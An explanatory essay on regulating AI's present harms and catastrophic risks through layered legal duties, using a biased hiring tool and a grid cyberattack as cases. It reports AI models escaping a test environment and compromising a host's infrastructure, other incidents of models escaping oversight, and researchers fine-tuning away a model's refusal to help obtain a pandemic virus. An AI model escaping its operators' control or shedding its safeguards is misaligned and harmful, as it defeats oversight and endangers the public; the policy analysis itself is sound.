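# Regulating AI's present harms and catastrophic risks together through layered requirements

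## What it means to regulate present harms and catastrophic risks in layers

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of law that governs how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. It has to deal with harms that are already happening, such as hiring software that marks women down, scams that use cloned voices, and chatbots that bereaved parents blame for a teenager's suicide. It also has to deal with harms that have not happened and would be far worse, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. Many laws address only one of these two kinds of harm. A layered regime aims to address both by placing mitigation requirements (legal duties to take steps that make a harm less likely or less severe) on the organisations at every stage between the chip factory and the person who gets hurt. A layer is the set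 of duties that attaches to one stage or one kind of actor.

### Present harm and catastrophic risk

A present harm is damage from AI that is already occurring and that people have documented. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, group such damage under discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Their examples include an algorithm that directed more health care to white patients than to Black patients with the same level of need, and WormGPT, a model on sale for $100 a month to people who wanted help with hacking and scam emails. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add psychological injury, citing lawsuits which allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. (The deaths are certain. What the courts have to settle is the chatbots' part in them.)

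Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes or enables mass death, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most capable models, sets numerical thresholds for it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

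That bar is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since a bad train crash can injure fifty people. It is also narrow, because the damage must come from one incident. A hiring tool that keeps a million women from getting interviews would not count.

Writers often call present harms near-term and catastrophic risks long-term. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four things that these labels combine: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The first two both concern time, so the four can be reduced to timing, certainty and scale. These three tend to be correlated, but they don't have to be.

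The labels "present harms" and "catastrophic risks" often mislead about timing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility that injustices from today's algorithms become irreversible. A small loss of control has already occurred. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scale of harms can change too, and *Bridging the Gap* (2021) expects AI's effects on surveillance, jobs and military power to grow more disruptive as capabilities rise.

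Certainty probably matters most to a regulator. Officials can count rejected applicants, but they have to judge the risk of an attack that has not happened from tests and near misses. Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain the drawback of waiting for better evidence. Early on, nobody can predict a technology's effects well, and by the time the effects are plain, it is often too late to change them.

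Confusing these dimensions has led people to mistake what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts doubted that it would arrive soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. The two disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and feasible.

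### The stages and who acts at each

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the actors in AI into seven groups, from chip makers to end users. Splitting the model developer's work into steps makes the list longer and more useful for assigning duties.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Firms make specialised processors and rent out computing power | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML; Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud providers |
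| Data | Suppliers collect, label and sell the material that models learn from | Web scrapers, data brokers, labelling firms such as Scale AI |
| Training | A developer turns data and computing power into a model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Testing | Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, bias and weak safeguards | The developer's staff; outside evaluators such as METR; government institutes |
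| Release | The developer opens the model to customers, or publishes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | The developer |
| Modification | Someone trains the model further or alters its safeguards | Other companies, researchers, hobbyists, attackers |
| Integration | A company builds the model into a product | Makers of hiring tools, medical software, coding assistants |
| Use | An organisation or a person puts the product to work | Employers, banks, hospitals, individuals; online platforms that carry the results |
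| Monitoring | Someone watches for failures and reports them | Developers, deployers, platforms, regulators |

The AI supply chain has the fewest firms at the top, where chips are designed and made. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. Cloud providers already meter each customer's use and can cut a customer off immediately. But these firms lack context about how their products are used, and a chip maker cannot tell a climate model from a weapons project.

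Later modification can undo a developer's safeguards. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a Meta model for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent roughly $200 on further training, compared with an estimated $5 million for the original, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues say that getting the recipe is not the hardest part of building such a weapon. Still, a law that required checks only before release would not have covered the altered model.

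A developer is the organisation that trains a model or builds a system and makes it available (European Union law says "provider"), so a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model is the developer of that tool. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own activity, such as the employer using the hiring tool. Curl and Rozenshtein call the company that makes the tool an "application deployer", which can confuse readers who move between American and European texts. One firm can also hold several roles, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein want duties to depend on the role rather than the firm. Google, for example, rents out computing power, owns a vast store of data in YouTube, trains models and sells products built on them.

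The stages also do not run strictly in order. Testing should resume when someone modifies a model, and a developer may use a model heavily inside the company before releasing it.

### Two cases

In Case A, an employer buys a hiring tool to rank thousands of job applications. The tool's vendor rents a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks and fit into many products) and trains it further on old hiring decisions. The tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

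Amazon's hiring algorithm, which Arbel and colleagues cite, did something similar. A system that learns from records of mostly men getting hired repeats that pattern. Deleting the applicant's sex may not help, because other details in an application can stand in for it. In case A, the fault could lie in the general-purpose model's data, the vendor's extra training or the employer's own criteria, and each rejected woman sees only her own rejection.

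Even measuring the fault involves a choice. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women meet the employer's criteria. A tool that shortlists those 80 people makes no errors by that standard but picks men at a higher rate. A tool that shortlists 40 men and 40 women picks both at equal rates but must leave out at least ten qualified men and include at least ten unqualified women. A duty to "prevent bias" doesn't specify which tool the vendor should build or whether the employer's criteria were fair.

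Case B is a cyberattack. A developer trains a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Defenders want the same ability so they can patch the flaws first. A severe attack, say on a power grid, could result from misuse, in which a criminal group or a state obtains the model, defeats its safeguards and directs it at the target. It could also result from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' ability to direct or stop it. Nobody orders the attack in this case, and it may begin inside the developer's own test environment, before any customer has used the model.

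Milder forms of AI misuse are already happening. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers actively use general-purpose AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. The safety report they cover, from February 2026, found that AI was not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously, but the Hugging Face episode five months later puts that finding in doubt.

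California's definition only partly covers case B. As worded, it counts a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but it counts expert-level assistance to a human only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A gang that closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage the attack caused.

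### Two senses of layering

People use "layering" for two different arrangements, and a country can have either without the other.

One kind of layering places safeguards at successive stages. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the engineering version, defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. A law does something similar when it gives the cloud provider, the developer, the vendor and the employer each a duty. The number of layers is a poor guide to protection, however, unless one also knows how they fail. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, all three miss the same attack once in a thousand. But if the same attacks get past all three, they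 still miss one in ten, and the second and third add no protection.

The other form of layering builds on existing law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that rules for frontier models often sit on top of narrower rules, in fields such as housing and consumer protection, that already deal with bias and exploitation. Sector regulators can then keep to the fields they know. Caputo finds a similar two-tier structure in the European Union's AI Act. The most capable general-purpose models carry special obligations because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act's ordinary provisions still apply when someone uses one of these models in, for example, critical infrastructure or decisions about access to education. Such uses can make a product a "high-risk system", which has its own strict duties.

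The two arrangements combine as a grid, with the stages along one side and the general and sectoral laws along the other. Some squares hold ex ante rules, which an organisation must meet before harm occurs, such as testing. Others hold liability, an obligation to pay for harm afterwards. In case A, employment discrimination law already covers the employer's use of the tool. A general AI law could add duties for the vendor at integration and for the model's developer at release, stages that employment law may not cover. In case B, sectoral law covers less, so most of the requirements have to come from the general law. Criminal law can punish the attacker if the police find them, and the grid operator may have security duties, but neither binds the developer while it trains and tests the model.

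Dividing AI regulation among agencies creates gaps and overlaps. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a health chatbot that answers both insurance and medical questions, and so may face conflicting obligations from different agencies. Other products fall outside every agency's jurisdiction.

### Why the two kinds of harm came to be regulated apart

Law has traditionally regulated how people use a technology. Arbel and colleagues give the examples of speed limits and restrictions on marketing tobacco to minors. Laws on discrimination, privacy and defective products, and agencies to enforce them, already existed when software began to sort job applicants and borrowers. In the United States these agencies include the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that such agencies can often act on AI products without new legislation.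 A woman whom the tool in case A rejects can therefore invoke an existing law, at least in principle.

Rules for frontier models began with different people, who were working on a different problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread fast. All three points direct attention to the developer, well before any particular use. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might extend to licences. It excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, because it considered targeted rules better suited to them. It also called frontier regulation only one part of a broader portfolio and wanted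 urgent action on the risks of current systems, so the separation between frontier rules and rules for present harms started as a division of labour.

The divide between AI safety and AI ethics hardened partly because researchers in the two camps seldom worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into "safety" (control of advanced systems) and "ethics" (fairness and accountability), and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, while safety researchers say that calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering.

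The figure may overstate the schism, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also say that policy frameworks increasingly mirror the split, but co-authorship data cannot show that one caused the other.

American statutes show the same split. Colorado's AI Act, from May 2024, addresses present harms by requiring developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models, whose governance had until then rested largely on voluntary commitments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January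 2026. Although the two laws address different risks, Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the press described both as landmark AI legislation. A legislator could easily conclude that one such bill is enough.

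## Deciding whether one regime should cover both kinds of harm

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI regulation should cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. They want "systemic regulation", which would add rules on AI as a technology, from research and training onwards, to rules on particular uses. An IBM representative told Congress to regulate only uses, such as credit decisions and the screening of job applicants. Arbel and colleagues called this approach myopic.

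Their argument has four premises:

- Many AI risks arise in the technology itself, so rules on particular uses will miss them.
- Lawmakers who regulate present harms now can amend those rules later, as new threats appear.
- People who worry about one kind of harm will help to pass rules on the other.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on AI's future, and where catastrophe is possible, this favours guarding against the worst case.

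A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others. Arbel and colleagues still want separate laws on, for example, AI fraud and autonomous weapons. They claim only that some systemic regulation is necessary, and that work on one category of risk need not hinder work on another.

### Risks that arise in the technology

Arbel and colleagues take their examples from both kinds of harm. Besides software that learns discrimination from old records, they cite models that can infer private details from scattered data and so threaten privacy wherever they run. They also cite highly capable autonomous systems, which are dangerous because people can neither predict nor fully understand them. Their other reasons for a general rule are practical. Passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and expensive, and officials cannot follow every product people build on a general-purpose model,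 especially when a copy can run on a home computer and leave no trace. A general rule may also catch harms that nobody has thought of yet.

The word "inherent" covers two different situations. In case B, the model can find and exploit software flaws before any customer uses it, so a rule that binds only users would come too late. In case A, the old hiring records may be the cause, and an employer could produce the same pattern from them with a spreadsheet and a simple formula. A duty on the developer of the underlying model would do little for the rejected women unless it also helped the vendor test the finished tool.

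Critics can go further and say that the two kinds of harm need different kinds of remedies. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective and treat it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions that carry old inequities forward and treat it as a problem of justice. An engineer can design a reliable off switch without asking whose interests a system serves. A rejected applicant needs an explanation, an appeal and perhaps compensation, but none of those would stop a model from attacking a power grid.

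Some safeguards work against each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic output have biased models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to train a model to be both robust (hard to fool with manipulated inputs) and private than to achieve either alone. A statute that required every safeguard in full would leave the trade-offs to somebody else, probably an engineer at the developer.

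The best reply is that both kinds of remedy need evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find researchers in both fields asking whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure, what data went into a model, and how to inspect a system that nobody fully understands. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The same exercise can reveal both toxic output and dangerous knowledge. The case for a single regime is therefore stronger for testing and record-keeping than for responding after someone is hurt.

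But the researchers who would have to design shared tests rarely discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025: 1,775 from the two largest AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from peer-reviewed venues and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Of the 3,536 papers with full text online, 95.4% scored low on both scales. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without real engagement, 59 engaged with and combined them, and 32 rejected the other field's framing.

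The 95.4% figure is easy to overinterpret. A paper that cites the other field only in passing still counts as disengaged, and 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers do this. A paper on noisy images also has no particular reason to discuss fairness. The scoring was rough too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was mediocre, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

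The 59 papers that join the two fields are more informative for a lawmaker. They mostly discuss values and governance, and none deals with robustness and resistance to attack, the subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Anyone drafting technical requirements to address both kinds of harm will find little joint research to draw on.

### Amending early rules

Arbel and colleagues expect lawmakers to find it easier to amend an existing AI law than to write a new one. Lawsuits over today's harms can also expose faulty systems before they spread, and an agency that screens algorithms before release has a better chance of noticing a dangerous one.

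Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives a reason to move in steps. Over time, people sometimes learn enough to assign probabilities to outcomes they couldn't estimate before. But he also notes that delay can lead to deaths, and that the same ignorance that makes waiting attractive prevents officials from calculating how much harm it will do.

For catastrophic risks, the main objection to a gradual approach is that it may take too long. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wants to start with transparency laws and use the evidence they produce to write binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* accepts that legislatures struggle to undo bad laws, which is a fair argument for starting small. But Amodei also thought that "powerful AI" was one or two years away, and Transformer calls his gradual approach "dangerously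 naive" on that timetable. The objection is weaker if progress is slower.

Amendment also depends on existing institutions and powers. A statute that lets rejected applicants sue employers creates no inspectors, testing laboratory or right to examine an unreleased model. Changing a few definitions in it would bring frontier developers within its scope, but nobody would be able to check on them. The premise holds better for an early law that sets up an agency with technical staff and the power to update its own rules. Arbel and colleagues have that sort of law in mind, but many laws on present harms set up no such agency.

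### Whether concern about one harm helps the other

Arbel and colleagues argue that concern about catastrophe can bring AI regulation attention, money, political momentum and supporters who would not normally campaign about discrimination or privacy. They draw a comparison with climate change, where people who accept the long-term danger are also more likely to recognise the extreme weather already happening.

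Their opponents answer with the distraction argument, the ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction diverts scarce money and attention. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords also warned against distraction, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although it did not rule out catastrophe. That article adds that people in poorer countries may bear the costs of investment encouraged by rich countries' fears. Critics fear that fairness will have to wait until somebody has dealt with the hypothetical dangers, a pattern Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice".

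#### The distraction experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

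Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the May and June studies, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. The closest result to a distraction effect came in May, when the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June, with a larger sample, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The June participants also rated immediate harms as likelier than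 existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are evidence against only one version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs, so *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating them as the end of that argument. They did not measure foundations' budgets or legislative time, which critics say are scarce. A parliament with time for one AI bill can choose the wrong one even if public opinion doesn't change. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

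Worry about chatbots and jobs may be more likely to help pass a frontier bill than fear of extinction is to help pass a discrimination bill. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. Concern rises more, they say, when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of them work for campaign and communications groups, so they have experience in this field and also a stake in it.

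#### The September 2026 letter

Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter to the United States Senate on 16 September 2026 that is a real test of the alliance. It followed a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed. Some of the organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on advanced AI. Others are known for work on consumer protection, children's safety or clean government, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and Common Cause. The conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed.

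They asked for the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted mandatory evaluations of the models by independent auditors, and federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed.

So groups with a record on present harms did lend their names to a campaign about catastrophic risk, much as Arbel and colleagues predicted, but the campaign offered little on present harms in return. The signatories say child chatbot safety also deserves attention, but they leave it out of their minimum demands, and they don't mention discrimination or privacy. No trade union signed, and neither did any organisation that works mainly on race or sex discrimination. The demand about state law would help victims of present harms most, because it would protect whatever the states have passed on hiring tools or chatbots. Signing a letter also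 takes little effort, so it doesn't show that these groups would stay united if someone offered to grant one of their demands in exchange for dropping another.

#### Opponents of a broad bill

A broad bill attracts opponents as well as allies. Employers with no view on frontier models may fight its hiring rules, and a frontier developer may fight its testing rules. Some opposition comes from people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers and found much work on ordinary faults in current systems. They warn that if the public comes to see AI safety as a project to prevent extinction, people who doubt forecasts of extinction may resist safety measures in general. This worry is plausible, but they did not measure such resistance.

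Whether a combined bill has a better chance than two separate ones depends on how much their supporters overlap. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 55 want rules on present harms, 55 want rules on catastrophic risks, and 30 members want both. Two separate bills would each pass with 55 votes. A combined bill could get as many as 80 votes if members who like one half will tolerate the other, but only 30 if they won't. Now suppose that each half has 45 supporters and only 10 members want both. Separate bills would fail, but a combined bill could still get 80 votes. Combining the bills is therefore risky, and makes most sense when neither would pass alone.

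### Guarding against the worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a gunshot wound, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. Someone who knew that the chance of the gunshot wound was one in ten million might well prefer A, but the rule is meant for situations in which no such number exists.

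Arbel and colleagues think that AI is in that situation, since its course is uncertain and hundreds of experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Yet Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, an article on which they rely, calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy". He allows exceptions, among them cases where nobody can assign probabilities, but even there he sees difficulties when precaution is very costly or eliminates very large gains. (He had been warmer in *Laws of Fear*, which presents maximin as particularly important for extremely bad outcomes.)

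Sunstein's 2024 article sets out three conditions under which John Rawls thought maximin fits best. The chooser cannot estimate probabilities, cares little about any gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that hardly anyone could accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. AI arguably meets most of these conditions, but it falls far short of the second because its potential gains matter a great deal. Arbel and colleagues themselves list earlier diagnosis of disease, personalised medicine and better prediction of disasters among AI's benefits. Sunstein also considers "miracles", extraordinary gains of unknown probability, to which maximin gives no weight.

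Arbel and colleagues reply that many of the gains come with losses, such as growth accompanied by unemployment. They also argue that human existence is already very valuable and that people will keep inventing things without extremely capable AI. Later generations can still choose to speed up, they add, whereas extinction is final. If an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic made powerful AI urgent, governments could relax the rules. A critic may answer that it would then be too late to build the system, but Arbel and colleagues respond that a small gain in readiness for uncertain threats cannot justify having no regulation. Still, the exchange supports Sunstein's point in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a strong enough principle of precaution forbids everything.

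Their most useful reply is that regulation need not mean a ban, which makes maximin largely unnecessary. Sunstein describes breakeven analysis, in which officials who lack exact probabilities ask how large a benefit would have to be to cover the cost. Suppose that testing and security duties cost $1 billion a year and guard against a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The duties pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. A ban that gave up $500 billion a year in benefits would have to cut it by 50 percentage points. Officials can find the first figure believable and the second absurd without knowing the true probability. The method fails when they can't give even a rough range for the probability, or when they treat extinction as an infinite loss, because then any cost looks justified.

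Maximin also cannot justify the regime's rules on present harms. A regulator who followed it strictly would consider only the worst outcome, and would spend every dollar on preventing catastrophe and none on biased hiring tools for as long as the money made the worst case less bad. This is exactly the danger raised in the distraction argument. Rules on discrimination and fraud do not depend on any theory of deep uncertainty, because those harms are already documented.

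### When present harms build towards catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether present harms and catastrophes are separate problems, as the discussion so far has assumed. In the usual account, which she calls decisive, a superintelligent system causes existential catastrophe through a sudden, overwhelming event. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, society gradually loses its ability to recover, and a trigger then causes an irreversible collapse.

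Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. People no longer believe official information, so governments cannot restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

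The same attack on a power grid might cause a week of disruption in a country with working institutions and a catastrophe in one without them. On this view, rules against fraud, manipulation and insecure products also reduce catastrophic risk by helping to keep institutions working. Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of regulation: bodies in each sector that monitor harms and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk, and central oversight of the most advanced AI.

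Kasirzadeh's replies to objections are uneven. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the world also recovered from the pandemic, and a collapse that spreads quickly is not necessarily permanent. She answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms by accepting the complexity and calling for better monitoring, though she admits that the monitoring systems still need a lot of development. The scenario establishes a possible route to catastrophe but not how likely it is. She also grants that not every social harm has existential implications, and the women in case A deserve a remedy whether or not their rejections weaken civilisation.

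In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) arrive at a similar concern with society's defences through different reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate species. In November 2026, with Bommasani, they called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but thought the speed of its effects would depend on how quickly people and organisations changed. They are equally critical of people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

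Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, rules on a few leading developers will eventually fail to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. They therefore want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. In case B, resilience would mean a grid operator that patches its systems quickly and can restart the grid by hand. This approach is practical because it doesn't require agreement on when powerful AI will arrive, or on whether an attack will come from a criminal or from a model out of control. It is weaker against harms that leave nothing to restore, and it does little for an applicant whose rejection looks like any other. Kapoor and colleagues were also announcing a research organisation, so they were setting out a programme of work that has yet to produce most of its evidence.

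People with very different forecasts about AI can still agree on some measures. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) support independent audits, transparency from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems autonomously. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, also signed the letter to the Senate. A legislature can apparently write some of these rules without first settling which forecast is right.

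### Three ways to arrange the law

A single law covering both kinds of harm makes most sense where the requirements overlap, as they do for testing, audits and incident reports. A single regulator can notice that a fault in a hiring tool and a fault in a coding assistant come from the same model. Developers get one set of definitions, and a combined bill may win a majority when neither half would alone. But its sponsors must win every argument at once, so a dispute over frontier models can delay protection for job applicants. Even after the law passes, work on the two kinds of harm will compete for resources, because the agency's head must decide how many staff to assign to each.

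Under **several coordinated laws**, employment regulators keep responsibility for discrimination, financial regulators keep responsibility for lending, and a specialist body takes on frontier models. Each law can use remedies that suit its harm, and if a court strikes one down, the others survive. This approach is close to Kasirzadeh's two tiers, and it suits a country whose agencies are already competent. But unless the laws use the same definitions and each agency has a duty to pass on what it learns, the laws will be uncoordinated and leave gaps.

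**A government can regulate only one kind of harm.** A short, specialised law is easier to pass and enforce, and sometimes other law already covers the rest. The Senate letter's signatories took roughly this approach when they asked Congress to set frontier standards and leave state laws alone. A small country where nobody trains frontier models might reasonably do the reverse and regulate only how organisations use AI. It would then rely on foreign governments to supervise the developers, and it would still need to protect its own power grid.

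## Choosing requirements that reduce both kinds of harm

Some legal requirements reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks, while others only group them together. Suppose a statute requires a developer to "assess and mitigate serious risks". One team checks whether a model treats men and women alike, another checks whether it can break into a computer network, and both put their results in the same report. The statute covers both harms, but neither team's work helps with the other's problem.

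Three questions help to tell the difference:

1. Which step towards the harm does the requirement block in case A, the biased hiring tool?
2. Which step does it block in case B, the cyberattack on a power grid?
3. When an organisation complies, does one action do both jobs, or do two separate actions share only staff, access rules and paperwork?

In case A, the steps are that a model is trained on biased records, it is sold without a proper check, and recruiters accept its rankings. In case B, the steps are that a developer trains a model that can exploit software flaws, an attacker defeats its safeguards or the model escapes on its own, and nobody stops the attack in time. A requirement that blocks steps in only one case may still be worth having, but its sponsors shouldn't claim that it serves both.

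The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has claimed that three requirements would reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks: legal liability for AI harms, closer scrutiny of training data and design, and human oversight of automated systems. Its one-page note, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, takes the first two from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and the third from the EU. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) makes the same general claim, that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. The Center's three proposals do less to address both kinds of harm than its note suggests.

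### Training data and design

A training-data duty requires a company to record where its data came from, check it for known faults and correct any it finds. In case A, this could block the first step. The vendor would compare how past recruiters treated men and women with similar qualifications, and drop or reweight the records if they showed bias.

In case B, the developer could filter code that exploits software flaws from its training data. That would also make the model less useful to defenders, and a model that programs well might work out attacks anyway. The vendor and the developer would be searching different data for different faults, so their duties share little more than a format for recording sources.

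The Center for AI Safety suggests that rules on training data may also prevent harm from goal misspecification, which means training a system towards an objective its designers didn't want. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system can acquire the wrong goal. The training data may not cover the situations the system later meets, or the reward signal, the score that training pushes the system to increase, may not capture what people intended. Better data helps with the first problem but not the second.

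Arbel and colleagues describe a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward in a training run, so the model learned to produce whatever human raters disliked most. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until the run had finished. An inspector who checked only the sources of the training data would have missed the error. A duty to review objectives and training runs might have exposed it, and Arbel and colleagues want oversight to cover objectives, training runs, and the system's architecture.

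The Center adds that stricter sourcing of data would slow "the dangerous pace" of research on AI capabilities. Someone who thinks the pace is safe will see the slowdown as a drawback, and it would not help the women in case A.

### Testing before release

In case A, the vendor can test its tool with pairs of applications that are alike except for details that suggest the applicant's sex, and compare the rankings. The vendor has to test the finished tool with the employer's criteria, because either the extra training or the criteria could cause the bias. In case B, the developer gives its model any software an attacker might add and has it attack a practice network.

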